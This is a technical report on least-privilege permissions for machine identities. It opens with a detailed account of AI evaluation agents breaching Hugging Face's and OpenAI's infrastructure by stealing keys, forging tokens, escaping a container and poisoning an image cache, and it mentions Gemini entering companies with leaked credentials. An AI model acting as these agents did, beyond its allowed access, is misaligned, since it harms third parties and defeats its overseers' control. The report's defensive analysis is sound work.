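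One of the keys was for Tailscale's VPN. Hugging Face used it to add build machines to its internal network, and the agents used it to add 181 nodes. A build machine has to join only once, so a single-use key would have let a thief add at most one machine, and only if the thief used it before the build machine did. Tailscale argues that the long-lived key was unnecessary and recommends workload identity federation. Hugging Face restricted access to its code repositories by network, and OpenAI reports that the agents used the VPN credentials to get around this restriction.

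The connector credential was the worst of the eight. The connector was part of a tool for managing access to Kubernetes clusters, and every cluster used the same credential for it. That credential belonged to `system:masters`, a built-in Kubernetes group whose members can do anything, regardless of the cluster's permission rules. Delinea quotes Hugging Face admitting that "we had wrongly provisioned that broker." The agents used the credential to become administrator on two clusters within one second, too fast for anyone to revoke anything. OpenAI says the agents listed about 54 clusters and other destinations. If each cluster had used its own connector credential with an ordinary role, stealing one would have exposed only part of one cluster.

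The agents used the stolen signing key to forge a token, which they then used to download a private 731-megabyte file of benchmark material from a user's account.

OpenAI says the agents went from running code in one pod to administrative and host-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. This fits Intelliway's timeline, in which the agents first probed Kubernetes at 10:10 UTC and reached the connector at 22:43. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. Judging by these times, short-lived credentials would have helped least on their own, because the node's credentials were already temporary and the agents used the VPN key one hour after reading it.

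### Limits that held

A GPT-5.6 Sol agent took over a different worker and obtained the node's temporary credentials. These let it read that node and its pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read Secrets. The credentials' Kubernetes permissions were close to what a machine needs to run pods.

OpenAI reports, however, that another agent combined TokenRequest with access to the kubelet to enter a privileged workload and become root. So a well-restricted node identity protects the cluster only if every program on the node is also well restricted. This is a reason for the example developer to check the storage driver's role before doing more work on the evaluation reader's role.

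The agents also failed to get anything into a Hugging Face release. On July 13 they used a stolen key, apparently the GitHub App token, to change a private repository and open a draft pull request. This started the repository's build workflow, which ran their code and contacted an outside address. The pull request was closed unmerged, and by July 16 Hugging Face had checked its container images and published packages and found them clean.

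In its description of the episode, OpenAI does not say who closed the pull request or whether a rule would have blocked the merge, so it is unclear how much the permissions contributed to this outcome. The agents' code had already run on the build system, and at TanStack, running code on the build system was enough for the attacker to take a publishing token. GitHub requires a separate permission before an app can change the files that define workflows. A developer can withhold it from an app that only edits code, so that someone with the app's stolen token cannot rewrite those files directly. However, the workflows may still run any code that person can change.

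The damage was limited partly because the agents weren't trying to cause more. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected to the benchmarks. These were the files the agents wanted. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that the agents made every destructive cloud call as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. An attacker who wanted to delete datasets would have left out that setting, and we can't tell from the logs of this attack how many of those calls would then have succeeded.

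Hugging Face told Fortune that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Those failures may include wrong guesses and faulty commands as well as requests that a policy refused, so their number does not measure how well least privilege worked.

Revocation worked better. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about credentials it had found among the agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Its monitoring had also connected the signals of the attack correctly but, as Delinea notes, failed to escalate the alert. The agents did most of their work over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious signals reach a responder within minutes on any day.

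### Inside OpenAI's own cluster

Agents also attacked OpenAI's research infrastructure separately, and this did not contribute to the breach at Hugging Face. They had already gained administrator access to the package server in June, using a credential that many research jobs shared.

On July 9, an evaluation job began tampering with the package server's cache of container images, and eventually stored the agents' own image under a trusted name. This created the same danger that the CI builder poses to the serving fleet, but the agents could do it by corrupting the cache, without permission to publish images. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload used the image. Pinning images by hash would have protected any workload that tried to use it.

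The more serious escalation came on July 19, in two separate runs. In one, agents exploited a publicly known operating system flaw to escape the package server's container and gain root on its host machine, then moved to connected systems. In the other, agents running on a different internal model searched a part of the server's cache that anyone could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left an encrypted signing key there, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The new agents signed themselves an administrator token, which the package server accepted.

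OpenAI says these agents did not need to keep a foothold on the server because they could create new administrator credentials at any time. Earlier agents had stolen a signing key from the server on July 13. If these agents used the same key, it still worked six days after the theft, far longer than any of the tokens it signed needed to last.

From the package server, the agents gained administrator access to a managed Kubernetes cluster and obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets manager, its cloud identity service and the research environment's build platform. They used these credentials to create internet-facing load balancers, which may have exposed a small part of the internal infrastructure. A package server has no obvious need for access to any of these systems. OpenAI's description of the escalation omits the permissions that connected one system to the next, so outsiders can't draw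 up a table like the one for Hugging Face.

On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related API calls by the package server's roles, which led OpenAI to the intrusion. Software that mostly distributes packages should make a fairly predictable set of calls, which probably made the unusual ones easier to detect. At first, OpenAI saw no connection to Hugging Face. By the early hours of July 20, responders had removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and shut down six of their pods.

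Earlier alerts had not led to the same response. On June 27, the monitoring tool flagged scanning on the research network, and responders traced it to a cyber evaluation. The on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On July 5, responders found an unauthorized account and took the package server offline, but cyber evaluations resumed two days later. The July 19 alert came six days after the agents' last reported activity at Hugging Face. OpenAI monitored its own identities, but most of the stolen ones belonged to others.

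### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI writes that the agents gained administrator-equivalent access to one connected cluster and created a privileged pod in another. Hugging Face writes that they had administrator access to two clusters. OpenAI may be counting what its agents demonstrably did, since it describes the access to the first cluster as "read-only inventory access," while Hugging Face may be counting what the credential permitted. Hugging Face's count is more useful for judging the credential. OpenAI also confirms root access on "at least one" production node, while summaries of Hugging Face's timeline give eleven.

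The accounts also differ on how the agents got the connector credential, and this difference matters more for deciding what to fix. In trackr.live's summary, the agents first got root through the storage driver and then found the credential while reading the cluster's Secrets. OpenAI says an agent read the connector's Secret with a compromised worker's service-account token. If that was the worker's ordinary token, narrowing the storage driver's role would not have protected the connector, because the worker, which processes strangers' datasets, could already read the credential.

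Each company was describing its own failures and had reason to present them favorably. But Hugging Face worked from its infrastructure logs and OpenAI from the agents' transcripts, so their agreement on the main steps is stronger evidence than either account alone. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* adds some outside evidence from 510 files that the agents had stored in public repositories. The files were uploaded over less than nine hours, but that period includes most of the escalation.

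METR (2026) and Redwood Research reviewed the agents' behavior at OpenAI. They were not paid, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000. Their review did not cover the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so this section relies on OpenAI's account of it. OpenAI hired advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings in that account.

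Even with records this good, one case can't show how common such credentials are at other companies, or how far a typical attacker would get with them. These agents were unusually persistent and wanted only a few files. The case does prove that the listed rights were sufficient for the steps the agents took, on real production systems with defenders at work. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened if any one right had been removed. Hugging Face told Fortune that AI agents let an attacker test more paths and replace failed ones faster. Closing the storage driver's path might therefore have delayed these agents by only a few hours.

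## Measurements of how many machine identities exist and how many of their rights go unused

At Hugging Face, a driver that only needed to attach storage could create pods across a whole cluster. Four companies regularly publish figures that help show how common such unneeded permissions are. All four sell products meant to reduce them, and they count different things: identities, permissions, keys and leaked secrets.

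### Machine identities per person

Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026), a survey of 2,930 cybersecurity decision-makers, reports the highest of the recent ratios, 109 machine identities for every human one. AI agents make up 79 of the 109. A year earlier, CyberArk (2025), which then published the survey, reported 82 to 1.

The reported ratio rose by a third in a year, but the two samples may not be comparable. According to CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1*, the 2025 survey covered organizations with at least 500 employees. The 2026 sample starts at about $10 million in revenue, which could let in smaller organizations. The comparison also depends on whether respondents in 2025 counted AI agents. If most didn't, the number of other machine identities per person would have fallen from about 82 to 30, which is hard to believe.

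These figures are also estimates. About 86 percent of the 2026 respondents were executives or senior managers, and Palo Alto Networks doesn't explain how the respondents arrived at their numbers. They expected human identities to grow by 56 percent within a year, but few companies could hire that quickly. In the same survey, 54 percent of top executives believed that their organization was completely effective at continuously enforcing least privilege, while 61 percent of practitioners disagreed.

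Microsoft counted identities with software instead. Its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* lists 174.3 million workload identities, a term Microsoft uses broadly, and 34.5 million human identities across its customers' clouds in 2023. That is about 5 to 1, but the same report gives the ratio as 10 to 1, or 50 to 1 for small and medium-sized businesses.

Both figures could be right, because the average of companies' ratios can differ from the ratio of their combined totals. For example, if one company has 900 people and 3,600 workload identities (4 to 1) and another has 100 people and 1,600 workload identities (16 to 1), the average ratio is 10 to 1, but together the companies have only 5.2 workload identities per person. Alternatively, somebody may have carried over the 10 to 1 figure from Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which gave the same ratio.

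The definition of an identity can change the ratio even more. Palo Alto Networks includes secrets, certificates and tokens, so one service account with three keys could count as four identities. If the example developer employs 400 people, it could truthfully report any of these ratios:

| What the developer counts | Number | Per employee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Service accounts and roles | 1,200 | 3 |
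| The same, plus API keys and certificates | 8,000 | 20 |
| The same, plus every running job, replica and AI agent with its own credential | 40,000 | 100 |

A higher ratio of machine to human identities doesn't necessarily mean more risk. If the developer replaces one shared training account with 200 narrow ones, the ratio rises, but a compromised account can do less damage. The number of machine identities is more useful for planning, because nobody can review 40,000 of them by hand.

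### The share of permissions in use

Using telemetry from customers' clouds, Microsoft found that identities used 2 percent of their permissions in 2023, and that workload identities used 3 percent. It classed half of all permissions as high-risk, meaning their misuse could leak data or disrupt a service. The previous edition of its report gave 1 percent for all identities and under 5 percent for workload identities.

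Administrator rights explain much of the unused access, because a program that has every permission will use only a tiny fraction of them. Microsoft counted over 51,000 permissions across the clouds and reported that more than half of all identities could use every permission on every resource.

One such account can greatly change the measured share of permissions used, depending on how the share is calculated. Suppose the example developer has ten checkpoint writers that each use four permissions. Nine have a custom role with exactly those four, and an engineer has given the tenth an administrator role with 10,000. Together, the writers use 40 of 10,036 permissions, or 0.4 percent, even though nine of the ten roles grant nothing extra. Averaging the share for each writer instead gives 90 percent, which barely reflects the role that could do the most damage. Microsoft's wording doesn't make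 clear which method it used.

An unused permission may still be necessary. A role for restoring checkpoints after a storage failure can go unused for two years, but Microsoft classes an identity as inactive after 90 days. Conversely, in the three-hop example, telemetry would record `batch-evals`' access to whole checkpoints as used, although the job didn't need it. Tools that remove unused rights have to account for both errors.

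Rare tasks can't easily explain such a wide gap between the permissions workloads are granted and those they use. Even if workloads needed ten times as many permissions as they used in 2023, 70 percent of their permissions would be excess.

Figures about particular kinds of access are easier to interpret. In over 500 risk assessments for the 2023 edition, Microsoft found that more than 70 percent of AWS accounts had at least one virtual machine with access to every S3 bucket. More than 60 percent of Google Cloud projects had a service account with the broad Owner or Editor role. Microsoft counted an account or project if it had even one such machine or service account, so these percentages don't measure how many identities have the access, though an attacker would need to compromise only one to get it.

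Some of the year-to-year changes are suspiciously large. Microsoft reported that the share of inactive workload identities fell from 80 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2023, and credited its permissions product. New customers with fewer inactive identities could have caused some of the drop. The series can't continue in its old form because Microsoft retired that product on November 1, 2025 (Dadzie, 2025, *Important change announcement*).

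### Old keys

*State of Cloud Security* (2026), by the monitoring and security software company Datadog, measures how long stored keys stay active, using September 2026 data from thousands of Datadog's customers. AWS users are permanent accounts that either people or programs can use. Among those with an active key, the share whose key was more than three years old rose from 20 percent in 2023 to 30 percent in 2026. For Google Cloud service accounts with keys, the share rose from about 17 percent to 29 percent. For Microsoft applications with keys, the share fell from about 17 percent in 2024 to about 13 percent.

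The sample excludes accounts without keys, so a company that is reducing its use of keys can appear to be managing them worse. Suppose a company has 100 keys, 20 of them more than three years old. It moves its newer programs to workload identity and deletes 33 recent keys. Now 20 of the remaining 67 are old, so the share of old keys has risen from 20 to about 30 percent, although the company has a third fewer keys and no additional old ones.

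Some AWS keys seem to stay active indefinitely. In the 2024 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security*, 60 percent of AWS users had a key more than a year old, and over half of those users had credentials unused for more than 90 days. The share of users with a key over a year old fell only slightly, to 59 percent in 2025, according to *Cloud security advances as ageing credentials put firms at risk* (Mitchell, 2025), and the 2026 data imply about 57 percent. Meanwhile, the share with a key over three years old kept growing.

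Build systems are relying less on long-lived keys, at least on AWS. Among organizations that deploy to AWS from GitHub Actions, Datadog found that 54 percent use only short-lived credentials from OIDC, up from 37 percent in 2024. The figure is 22 percent on Google Cloud and 5 percent on Azure. The remaining organizations still use at least one long-lived key, which thieves could take by copying stored secrets, as they did from CircleCI.

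Network conditions like those in the example developer's policy are also becoming more common. Datadog found that 55 percent of organizations had AWS policies with conditions on the network or account, up from 40 percent a year earlier. It counts any organization with at least one such policy, so the share that protects its most valuable buckets this way is probably lower.

### Working credentials in public code

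GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets, such as keys, in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024. Users made 1.94 billion public commits that year, so there were about 15 new secrets per 1,000 commits. Since commits grew by 43 percent, secrets per commit fell by about 6 percent.

Some of the 28.65 million secrets did not work. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counts many recognizable types of key without testing them. It did test the 24,008 secrets it found in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools and data, and 2,117 of them (8.8 percent) worked.

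Just over 64 percent of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked when the company retested them in January 2026. GitGuardian's other headline figure presents this as 64 percent of the secrets leaked in 2022, but the company retested only those it had confirmed as working. If one in ten leaked secrets worked to begin with, the ones still working would be about 6 percent of all secrets leaked that year. GitGuardian's description of the retest doesn't include the number of secrets.

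Nearly 70 percent of the same secrets had worked in January 2025, so their owners disabled only 8 or 9 percent of those over the following year. At that rate, half of the secrets that still worked at the end of that year would still work in late 2033. GitGuardian reports that 23 percent of the working secrets found in 2025 no longer worked when it retested them. It seems that owners who don't disable a leaked key early usually don't disable it at all.

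Private code is worse. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2 percent of the internal repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6 percent of public ones. It also analyzed what the npm worm of late 2025 had collected from 6,943 machines, of which 59 percent were build machines. These held 33,185 different secrets, and at least 3,760 still worked. (GitGuardian's report states that about 30 percent of the machines held more than ten secrets, but the numbers in its own chart add up to 44 percent.)

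In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three real companies during a security test run by Irregular, a company that tests AI models. According to a column in SC Media, Gemini entered two of them with working credentials leaked in public code repositories, and the third by guessing a password. Google publicly confirmed the break-ins in September. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said that all three companies knew about them and that Gemini had stopped once it was inside. The columnist adds that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI produced similar results in the same test.

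Gemini therefore needed no software flaw in two of the three cases, and short-lived credentials would probably have kept it out of both companies. The columnist doesn't say what rights the two credentials carried, so how much damage a less restrained intruder could have done is unclear.

### Whose accounts these are

None of the four companies drew a random sample. Microsoft and Datadog studied their own customers, which could bias the results in either direction. Those customers may have bought a security product because their permissions were poorly managed, or they may be more careful than companies that bought nothing. GitGuardian's public figures include students and hobbyists as well as companies. All four benefit from alarming numbers, although Datadog also published the improvement on AWS build systems, and GitGuardian published the commit counts that make its total less alarming.

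None of these reports separates AI developers from other companies. The closest category is the 454 respondents whom Palo Alto Networks classes as working in technology. A frontier developer probably runs many more jobs per employee than a bank does, and may have more engineers who can automate the cleanup. Applying the 109 to 1 ratio or the 3 percent figure to such a company would therefore be guesswork.

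### Why rights pile up

Default settings are the best-measured cause. Azure Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models, creates long-lived keys by default, and Datadog found that 97 percent of organizations on Azure keep that setting. Only 17 percent of organizations using Amazon Bedrock, a similar service, use its long-lived keys. The comparison isn't exact, since the Azure figure can include organizations that never use their keys, but someone who steals an unused key can still use it.

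Survey data also support the complaint that companies design reviews around employees. When Palo Alto Networks asked respondents how their organization defines a privileged identity, 84 percent chose a definition limited to people, and 15 percent chose the one that covers machine identities with access to sensitive data. CyberArk had reported 88 percent for human-only definitions in 2025. A company with a human-only definition could leave its inference servers out of a privileged access review, even though those servers read finished models all day. The surveys did not measure how often reviewers skip machine identities.

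The evidence about projects that end without anyone closing their accounts is mostly anecdotal. One respondent told Palo Alto Networks that credentials often stay active for years after a project is complete. Palo Alto Networks' *Microsoft Entra Permissions Management to Retire* describes an identity for a single migration that could still read and write production data months later, but presents this as a typical situation rather than a documented case. Microsoft's finding that 40 percent of workload identities are inactive is consistent with this pattern, but doesn't show how many of them lack an owner.

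Practitioners also say people leave old access in place for fear of breaking production. GitGuardian says engineers copy a credential into build systems, container images and several repositories, so replacing it may break something they forgot. Microsoft makes a similar point about identities embedded in code. Both explanations are plausible, but the companies measured how long access persists and did not test why owners kept it.

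Engineers have reason to fear removing unused permissions. If an engineer removes 100 of them and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being needed later, the chance that at least one removal causes a failure is 63 percent. The engineer will get the blame if a training run fails, but probably won't get credit for preventing a theft.

The claim that engineers write wildcards because of deadline pressure has the least direct evidence. Microsoft's figure for virtual machines that can reach every bucket confirms that very broad access is common, and Palo Alto Networks describes companies granting broad access first and planning to clean up later. But the deadline explanation comes from practitioners, and it would be hard to check from the policies, which don't include the reason for a wildcard unless the engineer left a comment.

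## Deriving permissions from observed usage

Engineers would have less reason to fear removing a permission if they knew whether a program still used it. Audit logs hold much of that information, and some tools use it to propose a policy, a method researchers call policy mining. Policy mining starts from what each program has done, whereas the example developer wrote its permission table by working out what each program needs.

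### From log lines to a policy

Suppose an engineer in a hurry gave `eval-42`, the evaluation reader for run 42, full access to the weights bucket and its master key. To cut the role down, the developer would take these steps:

1. Collect the role's entries from the audit log over a fixed window, often 90 days.
2. Map each logged event to the permission it required.
3. Generalize the file names, so that the policy also covers files that don't exist yet.
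4. Propose a policy with these permissions and names.
5. Test the policy against past requests that played no part in steps 2 and 3.
6. Apply it, and keep the old version.
7. Watch for denials, and restore the old version if a legitimate request fails.

Here are a few of the role's entries, much shortened:

```
Sep 14 02:10  ListObjects  prefix runs/42/
Sep 14 02:11  GetObject    runs/42/step-180000/part-001
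Sep 14 02:11  Decrypt      data key for runs/42/step-180000/part-001
Sep 21 02:11  GetObject    runs/42/step-190000/part-001
Sep 23 16:42  GetObject    runs/57/step-090000/part-001
```

Step 2 gives three permissions: `s3:ListBucket`, `s3:GetObject` and `kms:Decrypt`. Mapping events to permissions takes some care, because their names don't always match and one operation, such as a multipart upload, can need several permissions. *Least-Privilege Calls to Amazon Web Services* (Gill, Dietl and Tripunitara, 2022) covers least privilege for such calls.

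Step 3 involves more judgment:

| Rule for file names | Consequence |
| --- | --- |
| The exact files in the log | The next evaluation fails, because the new checkpoint has a new name |
| `runs/42/*` | Later checkpoints of run 42 work, but the read on September 23 would have failed |
| `runs/*` | Every read in the log works, and the role can read all 50 runs |

A single log entry from September 23 therefore determines whether access covers one run or all of them. That entry would look the same whether a researcher was comparing two models that afternoon or somebody was stealing run 57.

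*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an Amazon tool that makes this choice by a fixed rule. The tool looks for the strictest policy that allows every logged request, grants nothing the old policy didn't, and keeps the old policy's structure so that an engineer can read the change. In the paper's example, a role could perform any operation on encryption keys from any network address. The tool limited the role to encrypting and decrypting with one key from one range of addresses. Given the log above, the tool would have to allow the read of run 57.

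In tests on policies and logs from AWS accounts, the tool took less than five seconds per policy and, in the best case, removed 99 percent of the allowed actions. The new policies allowed every request in a set held back for testing, but such a test can't cover jobs that never ran while the log was being kept.

### Granting too much and withholding too much

A policy mined from logs can grant permissions the work doesn't need or withhold some that it does need, because the log doesn't record which permissions are needed. Xu and Stoller (2014) point out in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* that logs provide only a lower bound on what people are entitled to do.

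Reducing excess rights tends to leave more needed rights missing, and vice versa. In *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, Sanders and Yue (2018) weigh the risk of excess rights against the effort of correcting missing ones. They compared several ways of building roles from logs. When both errors counted equally, the simplest method, which grants the rights a user exercised during the observation period, performed quite well against more sophisticated algorithms.

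Their next study, Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, treats a policy as a prediction. An algorithm builds it from one period of the log, and the following period supplies the score:

true positive rate = requests the policy allows / requests made

false positive rate = unused combinations the policy allows / all unused combinations

Here, a combination is one possible set of values for user, action, resource and circumstances such as location. The data covered 4.7 million events by 38 people over 16 months at a software company that had given everyone full access to AWS.

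Policies with conditions on such attributes did much better than policies that listed only users and actions. With 30 days of logs, they allowed more of the requests people later made than the simpler policies did with 120 days. The algorithm's combined score, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.9963 with 7 days of data to 0.9993 with 30, then fell slightly to 0.9987 with 60.

For anyone guarding model weights, these scores overstate how good a policy is. The true positive rate counts every request equally, so a policy that allows 999,999 routine reads and blocks the one attempt to restore a lost checkpoint scores 99.9999 percent. The false positive rate is a share of all the unneeded combinations. Most of the experiments had 510 million possible combinations, so a rate of 1 percent would allow about 5 million unneeded ones.

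Sanders and Yue excluded events generated by software because these were "very consistent" and good policies were easy to derive from them directly. That is encouraging for the serving fleet, whose work is repetitive, but Sanders and Yue give no figures for this consistency. A training job that runs researchers' code may behave more like the people in the study, where the average active user performed 66 different actions in the first month and 168 over the full 16 months.

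### The chance of missing a rare permission

Suppose a program uses a permission at random moments, *r* times a day on average. Divide a window of *T* days into *n* short intervals. Each contains a use with probability of about *rT*/*n*, so the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − *rT*/*n*)ⁿ. As the intervals shrink, this approaches

P(missed) = e^(−*rT*).

| Window | Used about once a week | Once in 90 days | Once a year |
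| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | 37% | 93% | 98% |
| 30 days | 1.4% | 72% | 92% |
| 90 days | under 0.001% | 37% | 78% |
| 365 days | under 0.001% | 1.7% | 37% |

A recovery job that runs about once in 90 days therefore has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a 90-day log. Reducing that chance to 1 percent takes about 415 days of logs. If the developer has ten unrelated jobs of this kind, a 90-day log has a 99 percent chance of missing at least one, and a full year's log has a 16 percent chance.

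Real jobs don't run entirely at random. A job on a strict 90-day schedule appears in every 90-day window, but hardware failures tend to cluster, which makes an empty window more likely than the formula predicts for the same average rate.

A missing recovery permission also blocks recovery when the main copy of a checkpoint is already gone. The developer can put recovery rights in a separate role that the mining tool is not allowed to change. A better option is to rehearse a recovery during the observation window, so that the events appear in the log.

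### What the commercial tools leave out

According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the policy generator in IAM Access Analyzer examines up to 90 days of the audit log and produces a template. The template has placeholders for resource names, so the engineer still has to do step 3. The generator also has two gaps that matter a great deal for weights, which AWS lists in both its European and Chinese documentation.

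The generator does not identify data events, which include reading an object from S3. The central permission of the evaluation reader, `s3:GetObject`, would therefore be missing from its generated policy. At best, the console reports that the role used S3 and prompts the engineer to choose the actions. An engineer who picks every S3 action on every bucket has restored the problem that the exercise was meant to solve. (KMS's log can help here. Without bucket-level keys, it records the name of each file for which S3 requested a decryption.)

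The second gap is `iam:PassRole`, which AWS's audit log does not track. If the developer replaced `notebook-role`'s policy with a generated one, researchers could no longer start processing jobs. Somebody would have to add the permission back by hand, perhaps with the same `batch-*` wildcard that opened the three-hop path to run 42.

The generator takes denied requests into account, so an attacker's failed attempt could apparently add an action to the template. AWS also recommends the shortest possible window to save time, and the tutorial *Generating a policy based on access activity* uses seven days. That window covers a daily evaluation but would probably miss almost any recovery job. Both documents tell engineers to review the result.

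Google's equivalent, the IAM recommender, has the same maximum window of 90 days, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*. By default it waits until it has all 90 days of data, but an administrator can shorten the wait to 30 or 60 days for roles granted on a project. It does count object reads. In one of the overview's examples, a service account with 5,069 permissions used only four, to create, delete, read and list files. The recommender used machine learning to infer that the account would probably need a fifth.

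The recommender suggested replacing the Editor role with Storage Object Admin. This removes thousands of permissions, but Storage Object Admin still has 31, and granting it on a project covers every bucket there. The recommender can suggest a custom role instead, unless the organization already has 100 custom roles or the project has 25. A developer who creates a role for each job would soon reach those limits. The recommender also ignores conditional grants, which would include most of the narrow grants in the example developer's table.

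Google covers impersonation better than AWS covers role passing. The recommender reports service accounts that can impersonate accounts in another project through `actAs`, `getAccessToken` and several similar permissions. It rates all these findings as low severity and doesn't suggest removing a permission that the account has used in the last 90 days. It also doesn't report chains that stay within one project, like the three-hop example.

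### Netflix's automatic removal

Neither cloud's tool applies its suggestions automatically, but Netflix's open-source program *Repokid* can automatically remove an AWS role's permissions for services it hasn't used. Several of its features deal with the errors described above. By default, it skips roles less than 90 days old and waits seven days between scheduling a removal and allowing it. Administrators can exempt a role that needs a permission only occasionally. Repokid also stores every version of a policy it finds, so administrators can restore an old one with a single command.

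Policy Sentry's *Comparison to other tools* notes that Repokid's data source covers whole services, not individual actions. If `eval-42` holds every S3 permission but uses only one, it still keeps permission to delete checkpoints. AWS began adding data on individual actions in 2020, according to ramimac.me's *Steampipe + Access Advisor*. Repokid can also search all roles for one dangerous permission and remove only that, which might be more useful for a weights bucket.

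Repokid needs `iam:PutRolePolicy` on every role in every account it manages. An attacker who takes it over can give any role any permission, unless an organization-wide limit or a permissions boundary prevents this. Its compromise would therefore be among the most damaging in the company. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping Repokid out of the production account and applying its proposals there by hand.

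Companies that routinely derive permissions from observed usage have published few results. In *Reducing AWS Permission Explosion*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moolrajani (2023) described a generator that runs weekly on 90 days of usage. In one example, splitting a broad administrator role cut permissions per user from 75 to 32.

### Comparing two policies exactly

Replaying old requests tests a new policy only on things that have already happened. A formal comparison covers every possible request. AWS does this internally with a tool called Zelkova, which translates policies into logical formulas. Vatsa, Patel and Eiers (2025), in *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models*, explain the procedure. A solver looks for a request that satisfies

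new ∧ ¬old,

meaning that the new policy allows it and the old one doesn't, and then for one that satisfies old ∧ ¬new.

| Does the new policy allow anything extra? | Does the old policy allow anything extra? | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | The two are equivalent |
| No | Yes | The new policy is stricter |
| Yes | No | The new policy is looser |
| Yes | Yes | Neither contains the other |

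For `eval-42`, the developer wants the second row. The solver would also return an example of a request that the role will no longer be allowed to make. If the example is deleting a checkpoint, the engineer can approve the change at once. If it is reading `runs/42/optimizer-state`, somebody should ask the evaluation team. Long lists of such examples are tedious to read. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*, by Backes, Berrueco and colleagues, presents a way to condense a policy into a few statements of who has access.

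The comparison covers only the policies it is given, so comparing two versions of a role's policy misses any access allowed by the bucket's policy or a forgotten grant on the key. *N* is also missing from the input, so the solver can prove that a policy became stricter but not that it became strict enough.

### Policies written by language models

Vatsa and colleagues used this comparison to grade policies written by GPT-4. When given lists of 35 to 180 requests to allow or deny, the model always produced valid policies, which handled 84 percent of the requests correctly on average. At that rate, a list of 180 would have about 29 mistakes. When the model worked from a loose description in English, most of its policies fell in the last row of the table, because they allowed some requests that the correct policy denied and denied some that the correct policy allowed. Descriptions in a strict,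 database-like syntax produced a more precise policy in most cases.

GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. The study still suggests that it makes sense to have a model draft the policy and a solver check it. Later work on automatic drafting includes *CloudFix* (2025), which applies language models to repairing cloud policies, and *Reparo* (2026), which covers both writing and validating policies.

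### An attacker in the baseline

Policy mining assumes that the logged activity was legitimate. D'Antoni and colleagues state this assumption and consider it reasonable because companies often run applications in a trial mode before opening them to users. The assumption is much less safe for a system that has been in production for a year. If an attacker had been reading run 57 through `eval-42` every week, a mined policy would preserve that access. At Hugging Face, a policy mined from the weekend of the intrusion would have let the storage driver keep creating pods across the cluster.

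Even an attacker who only checks which permissions an identity has can distort the recommender's results. Google Cloud provides a call for this check, and the recommender counts every permission tested with it as used.

Automatic rollback has a similar weakness. If software restores the old policy whenever a request fails, an attacker who loses access gets it back by trying again. For any role that can read weights, a person should review the denied request before the old policy is restored.

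The developer can instead derive permissions from a clean rehearsal, running the evaluation from a reviewed image in an empty account with a dummy checkpoint. It can also compare jobs that do the same work. If 49 evaluation roles read only their own run and the fiftieth reads another run, the developer should find out why before granting that access.

### Research that changes every week

Permissions derived from a 90-day log reflect the last quarter's research. A researcher who tries a new dataset needs access that isn't in the log, while access to a dataset dropped in July may remain in the policy until October. Travis McPeak, who worked on Repokid, calls least privilege "a moving target" in the abstract of his talk *Automatic Least Privilege in AWS*.

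Narrow identities make matters worse because they may be deleted before they are old enough to analyze. If the example developer creates a role for each training run and deletes it after 60 days, the role never reaches the minimum age for Repokid or for Google's default setting.

The developer can get around this by mining one policy per job type. This pools the logs from all the evaluation roles, which also makes rare permissions less likely to be missed. If 20 roles each need a permission about once in 90 days, independently of one another, the chance that a 90-day log contains no use of it falls from 37 percent for a single role to e⁻²⁰, or about 2 in a billion, for the pooled log.

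The rule for such a type can't list run numbers, because next week's runs don't exist yet, so it has to express a relationship, such as "the checkpoint belongs to the same run as the job." Wu, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with RESTRICTER*, built a tool that finds conditions like this for Cedar, Amazon's policy language for applications. In one example, any reviewer for a conference could read any paper, but the reviewers in the log had read only papers in their own field. The tool added a condition that the paper's field must match the reviewer's. It found suitable general conditions for six of eight deliberately loose rules, and removed some of the excess access from the other two. The example developer could write the equivalent rule for S3 with matching tags.

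### Habits and permissions

A log also records access that a job uses but doesn't need. Every tool described here would keep `batch-evals`' unnecessary access to whole checkpoints, because the job uses it every night. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the log alone can't determine which policy is right, because removing any part of the unused permissions is consistent with it.

People who start from usage generally accept this and treat the mined policy as a draft. They argue that few engineers can list from memory which of thousands of permissions a program needs, but most can review a list of five and object to one that looks wrong. Policy Sentry, a tool that writes policies from a description of the task, recommends using it to write the initial policy and Repokid to remove unused permissions later.

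Reviewers of a draft find excess rights more easily than missing ones, because they can see and question a listed permission but may not notice that the recovery permission is absent. The solver's example of a lost request helps them find missing rights, as does asking each team which jobs run less than once a quarter.

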